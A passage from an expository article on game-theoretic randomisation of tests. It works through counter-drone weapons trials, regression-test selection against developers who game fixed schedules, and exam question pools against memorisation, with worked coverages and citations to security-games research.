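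Zero-sum games are also easier to solve. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) write this kind of problem as a single linear program instead of one for each reply. In the trial, the program minimises $V$ subject to $h_i(1-c_i) \le V$ for every scenario, where each coverage $c_i$ is between 0 and 1 and the coverages add up to at most 2.

### From coverage to a schedule

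The tester can't run 0.644 of a test, so the coverages have to become pairs of scenarios. The method described earlier, with the coverages end to end on a line and a random number $u$, can produce five different pairs here:

| Random number $u$ | Pair to test | Probability | Worst harm left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.198 | 1 and 2 | 0.198 | 6 |
| 0.198 to 0.604 | 1 and 3 | 0.406 | 8 |
| 0.604 to 0.644 | 1 and 4 | 0.040 | 8 |
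| 0.644 to 0.891 | 2 and 4 | 0.248 | 10 |
| 0.891 to 1 | 2 and 5 | 0.109 | 10 |

The swarm is in the first three pairs, whose probabilities add up to 0.644, as they should.

Statisticians call this systematic sampling. *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling* (van Berkel and Vondenhoff, 2026) gives the example of a statistical office that selects municipalities with probabilities proportional to their populations. Researchers on security games call it comb sampling, and Xu and colleagues trace it to *Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010), a study of allocating resources on road networks such as Mumbai's.

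The method is simple, but it leaves out many pairs. Xu and colleagues show that it uses at most $n+1$ different plans for $n$ targets. In the trial, scenarios 3 and 4 never appear together. Every draw also includes the swarm or the town, because they sit side by side on the line and their coverages add up to more than 1. These patterns don't raise the expected loss as long as the enemy knows only the coverages. If the enemy learns part of the draw, the tester can benefit from shuffling the scenarios before each draw, which keeps every coverage the same but allows many more pairs.

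### Missed flaws, costs and compulsory tests

A real test can miss a flaw, some tests cost more than others, and regulations or contracts may require certain tests. One rule handles all three in simple cases. If $d_i$ is the detection probability, $b_i$ the cost of a test, $f_i$ the minimum coverage (zero if no requirement applies) and $B$ the budget, the tester sets

$$c_i = \max\left(f_i,\ \frac{1}{d_i}\left(1-\frac{V}{h_i}\right)\right)$$

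and lowers $V$ until $\sum_i b_i c_i = B$. Coverage can't exceed 1, so $V$ can't fall below $h_i(1-d_i)$ for any scenario.

The next table gives the best coverage for four versions of the trial. In the third, a swarm test uses both units of the budget, while every other test uses one. In the fourth, the buyer insists on seeing the weapon work on a clear day.

| | Original trial | Detection 0.7 | Swarm test costs double | Clear-day test compulsory |
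|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swarm | 0.644 | 0.801 | 0.556 | 0.489 |
| 2. Town | 0.554 | 0.644 | 0.444 | 0.362 |
| 3. Night | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.149 |
| 4. Fog | 0.287 | 0.173 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 5. Unfamiliar drone | 0.109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Clear day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Loss with the best lottery** | 3.56 | 4.39 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| **Loss with the best fixed plan** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

When tests find a flaw only 70% of the time, the tester has to concentrate on the most harmful scenarios and drop the unfamiliar drone. The expected loss in a scenario becomes $h_i(1-d_ic_i)$, the same form that Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) use in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* for police searching warehouses. A tester who wrongly assumes perfect detection and keeps the original coverage will lose 5.50 instead of 4.39. That erases most of the lottery's advantage over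 the fixed pair, so estimating $d$ accurately matters almost as much as solving the game.

**Repeated runs.** If the runs are independent, $n$ runs of a scenario find its flaw with probability

$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

With $d = 0.7$, a second run of the swarm scenario adds only 0.21 to the chance of finding its flaw, while a first run elsewhere adds 0.7. The tester in this trial should therefore never repeat a scenario. Repeating the swarm can help if its flaws are especially hard to find. Suppose a swarm test finds its flaw only 30% of the time and the other tests still find theirs 70% of the time. One swarm run in every draw still leaves an expected loss of 7, so without repeats the lottery can't beat the fixed pair. With repeats allowed, the best plan always runs the swarm once, then uses the second run on the swarm again 57% of the time, on the town 39% of the time and on the night scenario 4%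 of the time. This lowers the expected loss to 5.81.

Once a scenario can be repeated, the tester can no longer judge a plan by its average number of runs. Always running a scenario once finds its flaw with probability 0.7. Tossing a coin to choose between two runs and none also averages one run, but finds the flaw with probability 0.455.

The same problem arises when one live trial can reveal flaws in several related scenarios. In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) study sensors on gas networks whose monitored areas overlap. They show that even finding the defender's best single plan against a known pattern of attacks is NP-hard. Their approximate methods work on large networks, but how close their solutions are to optimal depends on the network.

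A tester who can decide after each run what to run next has a simpler guide when the flaw's location doesn't depend on the test plan. According to Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, the searcher who wants to find a hidden object as fast as possible should always look next where

$$\frac{\text{chance that it is there} \times \text{detection probability}}{\text{time for one look}}$$

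is largest. Suppose a single flaw is equally likely to be in the fog or the night scenario, and detection is 0.7. After one clean run in fog, the chance that the flaw is there falls from 50% to 23%. The night scenario should come next if both tests take a day. If a night test takes four days, a second fog test is the better choice, with a 16% chance of success per day against 13%.

When someone hides an object to delay the searcher, the searcher has to check the boxes in random order. With six boxes, equal search times and a 0.7 chance of detecting the object on each look in the right box, Lidbetter's formula gives an average of 6.07 looks to find it, compared with 3.5 if detection were perfect. This model suits a programme that can keep testing until it finds the flaw, but the trial here has to stop after two runs.

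**Costs.** In the third version of the trial, the budget formula gives coverages of 0.566 for the swarm and 0.458 for the town, with a loss of 4.34. The tester could achieve these only by overspending on some draws and underspending on others, because a draw that includes the swarm leaves no money for the town and the two coverages add up to more than 1. If every draw has to stay within two units, the best lottery tests the swarm alone five times in nine, the town and night three times in nine, and the town and fog once in nine. Its loss is 4.44, only 0.10 higher. The lottery also helps more than in the original trial, because the best fixed plan now spends everything on the swarm and leaves the town untested, for a loss of 8.

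In general, the tester can achieve only coverages that are averages of plans within the resource limit. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proves that solving a security game is about as hard as finding the best single plan when each target has a fixed value. When scenarios need different amounts of the resource, finding that plan is the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard in general but quick to solve when the amounts are small whole numbers, such as range days.

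*Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) instead includes the cost of defending a target in the defender's payoff, so the defender pays for guarding a target even if nobody attacks it. That fits a tester who can spend saved money elsewhere, but the game is usually no longer zero-sum, and the simple calculation above no longer applies.

Making the clear-day demonstration compulsory raises the loss from 3.56 to 5.11, the largest increase in the table, because it uses half the budget on the least harmful scenario. If the buyer accepted a 20% chance of seeing the demonstration, the loss would be only 3.80. A compulsory swarm test would raise the loss only to 4.07, because the swarm already gets the most coverage. Test requirements should probably set a minimum probability where that is enough, because requiring a test every time can take much more from the rest of the plan.

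Requirements on groups of scenarios, such as "at least one night test in every draw", are harder to handle. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives a condition under which a lottery can reproduce any coverages that satisfy the constraints. The constraints must divide into two families, and any two constraints in the same family must apply either to separate groups of scenarios or to groups where one contains the other. Whole-number limits on day and night tests, together with limits for each type of terrain, meet the condition. Adding limits for each type of weather generally breaks it, and the tester then has to check whether the planned coverages are achievable.

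### If the enemy learns the draw

So far the enemy has known the coverages but not the pair that the tester drew. If the enemy learns the pair before choosing, it attacks the untested scenario that does the most harm. Weighting the harm for each draw (last column of the schedule table) by the draw's probability gives an expected loss of 8.32. Testing the fixed pair still gives a loss of 6, because the enemy already knew which scenarios were left out.

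The best schedule with the same coverages helps only a little. It tests the swarm and the town together in 55% of draws, which is as often as their coverages allow, and still gives a loss of 7.60. If the enemy sees the draw, no lottery can beat the best fixed plan, because every draw leaves an untested scenario with a harm of at least 6.

Enemies may also learn only part of the draw. Someone near the range may notice a swarm of drones but not know what else the tester ran. Xu and colleagues give a similar example with four targets and two guards, where the defender's expected payoff is 0 if nothing leaks. Suppose the attacker can always see whether the first target has a guard. If the defender uses only two plans, one guarding targets 1 and 2 and the other guarding targets 3 and 4, the attacker can infer the whole plan, and the payoff drops to −1.33. Randomizing over all six possible pairs,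 with each target guarded as often as before, gives −0.89. The best reply to the leak is to guard the first target every time, so the attacker learns nothing from watching it, and assign the other guard by lottery, which gives −0.33.

The same remedy works in the weapons trial. The next table compares four plans, including one with the most random schedule that keeps the original coverages:

| What the enemy learns before choosing | Always test 1 and 2 | Systematic sampling | Most random schedule | Always test 1, choose the other by lottery |
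|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the coverages | 6 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.07 |
| Also whether scenario 1 was in the draw | 6 | 7.13 | 6.38 | 4.07 |
| Also whether scenario 2 was in the draw | 6 | 7.13 | 6.20 | 7.02 |
| The whole draw | 6 | 8.32 | 8.13 | 7.02 |

If the tester knows that the swarm test is the one people will notice, always running it is the best choice. But if the leak concerns the town instead, this plan does worse than the most random schedule.

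Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, make the same argument for patrols. Defenders seldom know where information will leak, and the paper found that a plan built for the wrong leak can be worse than ignoring leaks. It also proves that no schedule can fully remove the problem. If the defender always uses all its resources and guards some target only part of the time, seeing whether that target is guarded reveals something about the others. The paper therefore recommends keeping the best probability of guarding each target and choosing the most random schedule that achieves those probabilities, with randomness measured by entropy.

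For simple games without travel constraints, shuffling the order before each systematic sample seems enough. In the 2015 experiments by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, shuffling performed almost exactly as well as the most random schedule. It takes a few lines of code, so a tester has little reason to keep a fixed order.

None of these schedules helps much if the whole draw leaks, so the tester has to judge how likely that is. If the enemy knows only the coverages when the draw doesn't leak, the lottery with systematic sampling beats the fixed pair as long as the probability of a leak is below 51%. If a leak can reveal only whether the swarm was in the draw, the limit rises to 68%, or 86% with the most random schedule. In this example, the lottery can therefore be the better choice even when secrecy is fairly poor, but a tester who expects to publish the results before the weapon enters service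 would do better with the fixed pair.

### Who chooses before the test

Enemies will usually choose how to attack after testing is over. They can't tailor an attack to a particular weapon until someone deploys it, and they can easily leave decisions about height, route or weather until the day of the attack.

An enemy who learns nothing about the draw and attacks two years after it faces the same odds as one who chose the day before it. Seeing the coverages doesn't help the enemy either, because the game is zero-sum and the tester's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. However, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the security games in actual use are not zero-sum. Iqbal and colleagues warn that even slightly noisy observation of the leader's move can erase the difference between leading and moving simultaneously. That wouldn't hurt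 the tester in this trial. What the enemy knows about the draw matters much more to the tester than whether the enemy has seen the odds.

Developers, contractors and anyone who wants to plant a flaw have to commit before the draw, so the lottery works against them even if the tester publishes the result immediately.

An enemy that needs a long preparation falls in between. Suppose it must start building equipment for one scenario before the draw. It then learns the whole draw and can switch, but switching late halves the harm it can do. Its best choice is to prepare for the swarm or the town, which gives the tester an expected loss of 5.94 with systematic sampling, almost the same as the 6 from the fixed pair. The lottery is better if a late switch reduces the harm by more than half. If switching is easy, the early investment hardly matters, and the fixed pair is better. A jamming system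 designed around one radio link may be hard to convert, while flight height is easy to change. The same weapon could therefore face both kinds of enemy, and a tester might reasonably use the lottery only for scenarios that require expensive preparation.

### Secrecy and repair

Only the draw and its results need to stay secret. But commanders have to know where the weapon has passed its tests, and the developer has to know what to fix, so the number of people who could leak the draw grows quickly. Simulations and laboratory tests are probably easier to hide than a swarm over an open range. Later software updates could also reveal the draw if the release notes describe what changed.

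Repair matters even more, because finding a flaw doesn't stop an enemy from using it. If the developer repairs a flaw with probability $r$, the expected loss in a scenario becomes $h_i(1-r\,d_i\,c_i)$. Perfect tests with 70% of repairs successful therefore give the same loss, 4.39, as tests that find 70% of flaws with every repair successful. With no repairs, the swarm flaw causes a loss of 10 under every plan, unless commanders stop using the weapon in that scenario. A leaked test report also does more harm when repairs fail, because the enemy learns from it which flaws still work.

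Repairs can also make up for a leaked draw if there is time for another round before the enemy attacks. Suppose the first pair leaks and the tester then tests the two most harmful scenarios remaining. After the fixed pair, these are night and fog, so the enemy's best remaining option is the unfamiliar drone, with a harm of 4. After a pair drawn by lottery, the second round usually gives the same result, but a draw of scenarios 2 and 5 leaves fog open, with a harm of 5. The average loss with the lottery is 4.11, only 0.11 more than with the fixed plan. A third round would cover all six scenarios and make the lottery unnecessary, provided that later software updates don't bring the repaired flaws back.

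## Regression tests and the developer who knows the schedule

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a software change to check that existing features still work. The simplest policy is to rerun everything, but test suites grow with the software until this becomes impractical (Yoo and Harman, 2010). Teams then run a subset, and developers often know which one. *Randomizing Regression Tests Using Game Theory* (Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe, 2013) points out that developers may "game" this by submitting poorly tested code where no test will reach. The temptation grows as a deadline approaches.

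The proposed remedy is to choose the tests by lottery, with odds taken from a Stackelberg game. As long as the tester draws the tests after the developer submits the code, the leaks that mattered so much in the counter-drone trial do no harm here. Developers of weapons software have the same opportunity to game the tests whenever an update requires a retest.

### Five requirements and one test

In the worked example from Kukreja and colleagues, the software has to meet five requirements, which correspond to scenarios. The tester can test one of them, and the developer picks one to neglect. In the table, the first number in each pair applies if the tester tests the neglected requirement, and the second applies if not.

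| Requirement | Tester's payoffs | Developer's payoffs | Best coverage | Tester expects, best coverage | Developer expects, equal odds | Tester expects, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −10 | −7, 4 | 0.140 | −8.32 | 1.8 | −7.6 |
| 2 | 7, −4 | −1, 3 | 0.134 | −2.52 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 6, −1 | −6, 5 | 0.231 | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 9, −9 | −3, 7 | 0.454 | −0.83 | 5.0 | −5.4 |
| 5 | 9, −9 | −10, 3 | 0.041 | −8.26 | 0.4 | −5.4 |

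Kukreja and colleagues solved the game with ERASER, one of the airport algorithms, but the formula for the attack set gives the same answer by hand. With all five requirements in the set, the developer's expected payoff is

$$x = \frac{\frac{4}{11}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{5}{11}+\frac{7}{10}+\frac{3}{13}-1}{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{13}} = 2.46.$$

The developer has an expected payoff of 2.46 from any of the five requirements. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, it picks the one that is best for the tester, requirement 3, and the tester's expected payoff is 0.61. If the tester is instead equally likely to test every requirement, the developer picks requirement 4 and the tester's expected payoff is −5.4, about 6 points lower than with the game's lottery.

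Equal odds are a weak baseline, though. Suppose the tester tests requirement 4 every time and everyone knows it. The developer's best choice is then requirement 3, which earns it 5 points and leaves the tester with −1. The lottery improves the tester's score by only 1.6 points over this fixed plan. Kukreja and colleagues present the lottery as a way to avoid predictable schedules, but their slides compare it with equal odds instead of a predictable schedule.

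### Steering the developer

The counter-drone trial was a zero-sum game, so the tester could only limit the damage. The regression game isn't zero-sum, because the two players value the requirements differently. If the developer neglects requirement 1 without being caught, the developer gains 4 and the tester loses 10, whereas for requirement 3 the developer gains 5 and the tester loses only 1. The tester can therefore use the test to steer the developer towards neglecting requirement 3. The tester loses 9 if a flaw in requirement 5 is missed, but that requirement needs very little coverage because the developer has little to gain from neglecting it and loses 10 if caught.

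The tester can steer the developer only if the developer knows the odds. Otherwise, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium. In this example, the tester's coverage stays the same, but the developer now randomizes which of the five requirements it neglects and neglects requirement 3 only a third of the time. The tester's expected payoff falls from 0.61 to −3.13. Korzhyk and colleagues show that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, so the tester doesn't have to guess which one the developer is playing. Publishing the odds raises the tester's expected payoff by up to 3.7 points, much more than the lottery's advantage over the fixed plan.

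### Why the best lottery ends in a tie

The whole benefit depends on which of the five requirements the developer picks when it is indifferent among them. If it picks requirement 1 instead of requirement 3, it loses nothing and the tester gets −8.32. If it picks at random, the tester averages −3.86, though that assumption fits hardware failures better than developers.

The tie results from how the tester allocates coverage, not from these particular payoffs. As in ORIGAMI, spare coverage is wasted on requirements the developer won't pick, so the tester moves it to requirement 3 until another requirement becomes equally attractive to the developer. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes ties as a recurring feature of security games.

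Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove a general version. They call a leader's best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If all the payoffs are random draws from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single fixed plan and stable, or a true lottery and unstable. The proof has two steps:

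1. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff changes in a straight line as the probabilities change. The best commitment therefore lies at a corner of the region where that reply is optimal. A corner that isn't a fixed plan must lie on a border with another reply, which means a tie.
2. Two tied replies give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence, and random payoffs rule out coincidences.

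They also show that when the leader's payoffs vary widely, the difference in the leader's payoff between the tied replies is unlikely to be tiny. In the regression game, this difference is 8.94, almost half the distance between the tester's best and worst payoffs.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover testing games, because their payoffs have too much structure to count as random. For example, if the developer neglects requirement 3, the tester gets −1 whether the test went to requirement 1 or 2. But the argument about moving coverage leads to the same tie. Ties don't hurt the leader in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. The lottery in the counter-drone trial therefore did not have this weakness.

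### The standard reply and its limits

Defenders of the optimistic rule reply that the tester can break the tie itself. Lowering the coverage of requirement 3 from 0.231 to 0.223 and spreading the difference over the other four puts requirement 3 ahead by 0.1 in the developer's payoff, while the tester's expected payoff drops only from 0.61 to 0.56. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to justify the rule. Bulinski and colleagues accept it with reservations, agreeing that in almost every game, a leader who expects ties to go against it can still get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff.

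Guo and colleagues showed that this reply can fail when tests come in bundles, because the tester may be unable to lower one coverage and raise the others. In their example with four targets, the defender expects −1/3 under the optimistic rule. Small changes to that plan can secure at most about −2/3, although a quite different lottery can get close to −1/2. The simplest case is two requirements that share a single test suite and offer the developer the same payoffs. No change in coverage can make the developer prefer one to the other, so the tester should assume the developer will choose the one that is worse for the tester. The problem mostly disappears if the tester may drop any part of a bundle.

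Errors in the payoffs are more troublesome, because they affect even tests that the tester can schedule separately. Nobody could estimate a developer's gain from cutting corners to within 5%, and an error of that size can change which requirement the developer neglects. In the adjusted lottery, the developer's expected payoff is 0.1 higher for neglecting requirement 3 than for neglecting requirement 1. If the gain from neglecting an untested requirement 1 is really 4.2 instead of 4, the expected payoffs become 2.62 for requirement 1 and 2.55 for requirement 3. The developer then neglects requirement 1, and the tester's expected payoff is −8.31 instead of 0.56.

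A developer may also misjudge the odds or not bother to work out the best response. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) adapts the security algorithms to human followers with limited rationality and limited observations. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) treats all these causes alike by letting the follower choose any action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best available. The leader prepares for whichever of those actions is worst for the leader. As $\delta$ grows, the leader's payoff falls or stays level, but it never drops below what the leader could guarantee if the follower could choose any action.

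In the regression game this protection turns out to be cheap. The best coverage that keeps requirement 3 ahead by $\delta$ gives the tester about

$$0.61 - 0.54\,\delta.$$

If each of the developer's payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, the difference between the payoffs for two requirements may be wrong by up to 1. A lead of 1 covers that error and leaves the tester with 0.07.

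Gan and colleagues prove a general bound on this loss, which depends on the largest lead the leader can give to the choice that is hardest to promote. In the regression game that choice is requirement 5, which can be given a lead of at most 0.62. For $\delta = 0.1$ the bound allows a loss of 3.1 points, while the true loss is 0.05, so the bound holds but is probably too loose to use for planning. They also show that even approximating the best robust plan is NP-hard in general. This hardly matters with five requirements, but a weapons tester with thousands of scenarios would have to settle for something simpler.

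### The cautious plan

A tester who doesn't trust the developer's payoffs at all can ignore them and make the worst possible result as good as it can be. This is the maximin plan. Only requirements 1, 4 and 5 need coverage, because an untested requirement 2 or 3 costs the tester just 4 or 1. Setting the tester's expected payoffs from the three equal gives

$$-10+12c_1 = -9+18c_4 = -9+18c_5 = V, \qquad c_1+c_4+c_5=1,$$

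so $V$ is −30/7, or −4.29. The coverage is 0.476 for requirement 1 and 0.262 each for requirements 4 and 5.

The next table compares this plan with the others. Kukreja and colleagues calculated the first two rows; the rest are new calculations from their payoffs. The "lead" is the developer's payoff from its first choice minus its payoff from its second.

| Plan | Coverage of requirements 1 to 5 | Developer's first choice | Lead | Tester's payoff if the developer responds as modelled | Tester's payoff from the worst choice |
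|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 0.2 each | 4 | 2.2 | −5.40 | −7.60 |
| Best lottery | 0.140, 0.134, 0.231, 0.454, 0.041 | 3 | 0 | 0.61 | −8.32 |
| Always test 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Lottery with a lead of 0.1 | 0.141, 0.138, 0.223, 0.455, 0.043 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | −8.31 |
| Lottery with a lead of 1 | 0.153, 0.172, 0.153, 0.469, 0.053 | 3 | 1 | 0.07 | −8.16 |
| Cautious plan | 0.476, 0, 0, 0.262, 0.262 | 3 | 0.62 | −1 | −4.29 |
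| Lottery with a floor of −6 | 0.333, 0, 0.143, 0.357, 0.167 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

If the developer responds as modelled, the cautious plan gives the tester −1, the same as always testing requirement 4. Its worst case is −4.29 instead of −10, so the fixed plan has little advantage here beyond its simplicity. The lottery with a lead of 1 is better than the fixed plan on both measures and equally robust. The choice between that lottery and the cautious plan depends on how much the tester trusts the model. The cautious plan has the higher expected payoff if there is more than about a 22% chance that the developer will make the choice that hurts the tester most.

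The last row is a compromise. The tester keeps its expected payoff at −6 or higher whatever the developer picks, and then steers the developer as well as it can. The tester gets 0 if the developer picks requirement 3. Requirement 4 is equally good for the developer, but it leaves the tester only 2.57 worse off. The tester has used its coverage to make the seriously damaging choices, requirements 1 and 5, worth at least 2.6 less to the developer than its best option, so a small error in the payoffs no longer leads to disaster. For a tester with rough estimates, this may well be the most sensible plan in the table.

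The coverage in the best lottery depends only on the developer's payoffs, while the coverage in the cautious plan depends only on the tester's. This favours the cautious plan, because a weapons tester can estimate how bad a failure over a town would be but has much less idea of what a contractor saves by skimping on the software for that scenario. In the counter-drone trial the two plans were the same because the game was zero-sum.

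### What nobody has tried with real developers

Kukreja and colleagues call their work a "new ideas paper" and give an example but no trial. They planned to build a testing framework and evaluate it on open source projects. No published study since then seems to have measured how working developers respond to such a lottery.

They hope that the lottery will deter developers from submitting poorly tested code. One of their slides lets the developer choose between insufficiently tested code and perfect code, but the game with five requirements omits the perfect code. The developer has to neglect something and can expect to gain 2.46 by doing so. If careful work on every requirement were worth 0 to the developer, the tester could make neglect unprofitable only by covering the five requirements with probabilities of at least 36%, 75%, 45%, 70% and 23%, which takes 2.5 tests on average. With one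 test, the tester can't deter neglect and can only use the lottery to shift it to where it does the least harm.

Later work on developers' incentives suggests that deterrence can take fewer resources than that. *Game-theoretic Analysis of Development Practices* models a team whose members have slipped into writing quick and dirty code. Adding one reviewer who catches only 25% of the shortcuts is enough to make careful work the better choice, so the reviewer doesn't need to examine every change in depth. The figure depends on the team's payoffs, and 25% would deter neglect of only one of the five requirements above. The paper also surveys earlier uses of game theory in software engineering and finds highly idealised models that rarely draw on data from real projects, a description that also fits the regression game.

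The closest thing to an empirical test comes from computer security. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020) considers an organization that can't run every malware detection tool and whose attackers will exploit the gaps left by a fixed selection. It computes a lottery over sets of tools, with parameters estimated from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning dataset, and the US National Vulnerability Database. The lottery beat several natural alternatives under a wide range of assumptions. Estimating parameters from data improves on inventing payoffs, but data on malware and software flaws can't show how attackers would respond to the lottery, so that part still depends on the model.

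A trial with developers would also have to separate deterrence from the benefit of running new tests. According to *A probabilistic alternative to regression suites*, a common complaint about automated regression suites is that a test becomes less likely to find bugs the more often it runs. Some teams therefore generate new tests at random each time, which can help even if no developer is gaming the tests. A team that switched to a lottery and found more bugs wouldn't know which effect was responsible. To find out, it could run the same lottery for two groups of developers, announce the odds to only one, and later test all the code that the draws had skipped. If the model is right, the group that knew the odds should have left its worst code in the areas where bugs mattered least to the tester.

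## Exam questions and the test taker who prepares for them

The developer in the regression game looked for code that the tests would miss, whereas someone preparing for an exam studies what it is likely to contain. Li and Conitzer (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, model this as a Stackelberg game. They assume that questions leak, since anyone can find driving-test questions online. But people can memorize only so many answers, and a tester can exploit this by drawing the questions at random.

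The tester commits to a lottery that draws $t$ questions from a pool of $n$. The test taker can't answer the "hard" questions in the pool without memorizing the answers, and can memorize only $m$ of them. In a weapons trial, the questions are scenarios, and memorizing means tuning the weapon to do well in a particular trial without improving it for combat. Li and Conitzer mention a case closer to arms control, in which nuclear inspectors can visit only a few sites and the inspected state can clean up only a few.

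### Twenty questions, three asked

Suppose all 20 questions in a pool are hard for the test taker, who can memorize 10 of them. The tester asks three, and the test taker must answer all three correctly to pass. If the tester always asks the same three, the test taker memorizes them and is certain to pass. If every set of three is equally likely, there are 1,140 possible tests, and 120 of them contain only memorized questions. The chance of passing is then 120/1,140, or about 10.5%.

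No other lottery can do better when the questions are identical. The test taker can pick the 10 questions to memorize at random, and then any three that the tester asks will all be among them with probability

$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\times\frac{8}{18} = 0.105.$$

So the tester can't push the chance below 10.5%, and the even draw holds it there.

Even when every question has equal coverage, a test taker can exploit a method that produces few different tests. Systematic sampling, which lays the coverages end to end along a line, also gives each question a coverage of 0.15, but with a fixed order it produces only 20 different tests. A test taker who knows the order can memorize questions 1 to 4, 8 to 10 and 15 to 17, which contain eight of those tests, and pass 40% of the time. Shuffling the questions before each draw lowers the pass rate back to 10.5%.

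If the pool grows from 20 questions to 40, the same test taker passes only 1.2% of the time, even though the tester still asks just three. For a weapons tester, enlarging the pool may be the cheapest improvement, because preparing an extra scenario that might come up usually costs less than running one.

### Pass marks and points

Li and Conitzer distinguish pass-fail tests, where one wrong answer means failure, from scored tests, where each wrong answer loses points. In a scored test the losses add up, so only the coverages matter. If each question is worth one point, the test taker above loses 1.5 points on average under both the even draw and systematic sampling.

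That makes scored tests easy to solve. Write $x_q$ for the coverage of question $q$ and $s_q$ for its points. Test takers come in types $\theta$, each with a probability $p_\theta$, a set of hard questions $H_\theta$, a memory $m_\theta$ and an importance to the tester $v_\theta$. The tester solves

$$\max \sum_\theta p_\theta V_\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_\theta \le v_\theta \sum_{q \in H_\theta \setminus M} s_q x_q \ \text{ for every } M \subseteq H_\theta \text{ with } m_\theta \text{ questions},$$

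with coverages between 0 and 1 that add up to $t$. There are 184,756 ways to memorize 10 questions out of 20, and each adds a constraint. But the solver needs to check only one of them per type, because the best questions to memorize are always those with the largest $s_q x_q$.

In a pass-fail test the whole set of questions matters, and the computation becomes hard for two reasons. First, even if nobody memorizes anything, choosing the tests can be hard. If each possible fault in a weapon shows up in exactly two scenarios, deciding whether $k$ tests can catch every fault is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Second, when test takers can memorize many questions and some pairs of questions never appear together, it can be very hard to work out which set is best to memorize, even if the test asks only two questions. Small cases are still manageable. Li and Conitzer's program solved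 pass-fail tests with up to 35 possible questions and 100 types of test taker in seconds when the tester asked three questions and nobody could memorize more than three.

Ties caused trouble in the regression game, but they do not in either kind of test. A test taker's payoff is the tester's loss multiplied by a constant for each type, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Publishing the odds therefore changes nothing, as in the counter-drone trial.

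### When some questions are better than others

Suppose there are four questions and the tester can ask one. Weak test takers find all four hard, strong ones find only questions 1 and 2 hard, and everyone can memorize one answer. The tester wants to fail both groups. Drawing from all four with equal odds fails 75% of the weak and 25% of the strong, while drawing from questions 1 and 2 with equal odds fails half of each group. So the tester should use all four questions if most test takers are weak and only the first two if most are strong. Unequal odds don't help in either case. Li and Conitzer prove that for every pass-fail test with a single question, there is an optimal way to draw the question that gives equal odds to each question in some subset of the pool and never uses the rest.

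In the researchers' simulations, the calculation gained little over an even draw from the whole pool when they chose each test-taker type's hard questions at random. For scored tests with a pool of 30 questions, of which three were asked and at most three memorized, it raised the tester's payoff by less than about 10%. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, so that anyone who failed an easier question also failed all the harder ones, the payoff was more than five times as high as with an even draw.

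Most of that second gain comes from leaving out easy questions. In these simulations no one found more than six questions hard, so an even draw from 30 wasted four-fifths of the test. Drawing evenly from the six hardest would have multiplied the payoff by exactly five, which leaves perhaps 5 to 15% for the finer calculation. A tester who removes the scenarios that any weapon would pass and draws evenly from the rest probably gets most of the benefit. Ignoring preparation is much worse, because the plan that would be best if nobody memorized anything did many times worse than the best lottery when Li and Conitzer tried it.

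### A weapon tuned to the trial

In another version of the counter-drone trial, there are still six scenarios and two tests, but a contractor can tune the weapon to pass two scenarios by exploiting features of the test range. The weapon fails any other scenario the tester runs. The tester wants to expose as much harm as possible and the contractor wants to hide it, so this is a scored test in which each scenario's points equal its harm.

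The contractor tunes for the two scenarios where harm times coverage is largest. The tester should therefore keep that product equal across the scenarios it uses. With the first five in use, the product is

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}} = 2.38.$$

The contractor hides two of the five, so the trial exposes an expected harm of 3 × 2.38, or 7.13. Giving all six scenarios equal odds would expose 5.67, and announcing a fixed pair would expose nothing.

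| Scenario | Harm | Best coverage against an enemy who looks for gaps | Best coverage against a contractor who tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swarm under jamming | 10 | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| 2. Attack over a town | 8 | 0.554 | 0.297 |
| 3. Low approach at night | 6 | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| 4. Attack in fog | 5 | 0.287 | 0.475 |
| 5. Unfamiliar type of drone | 4 | 0.109 | 0.594 |
| 6. Single drone on a clear day | 2 | 0 | 0 |

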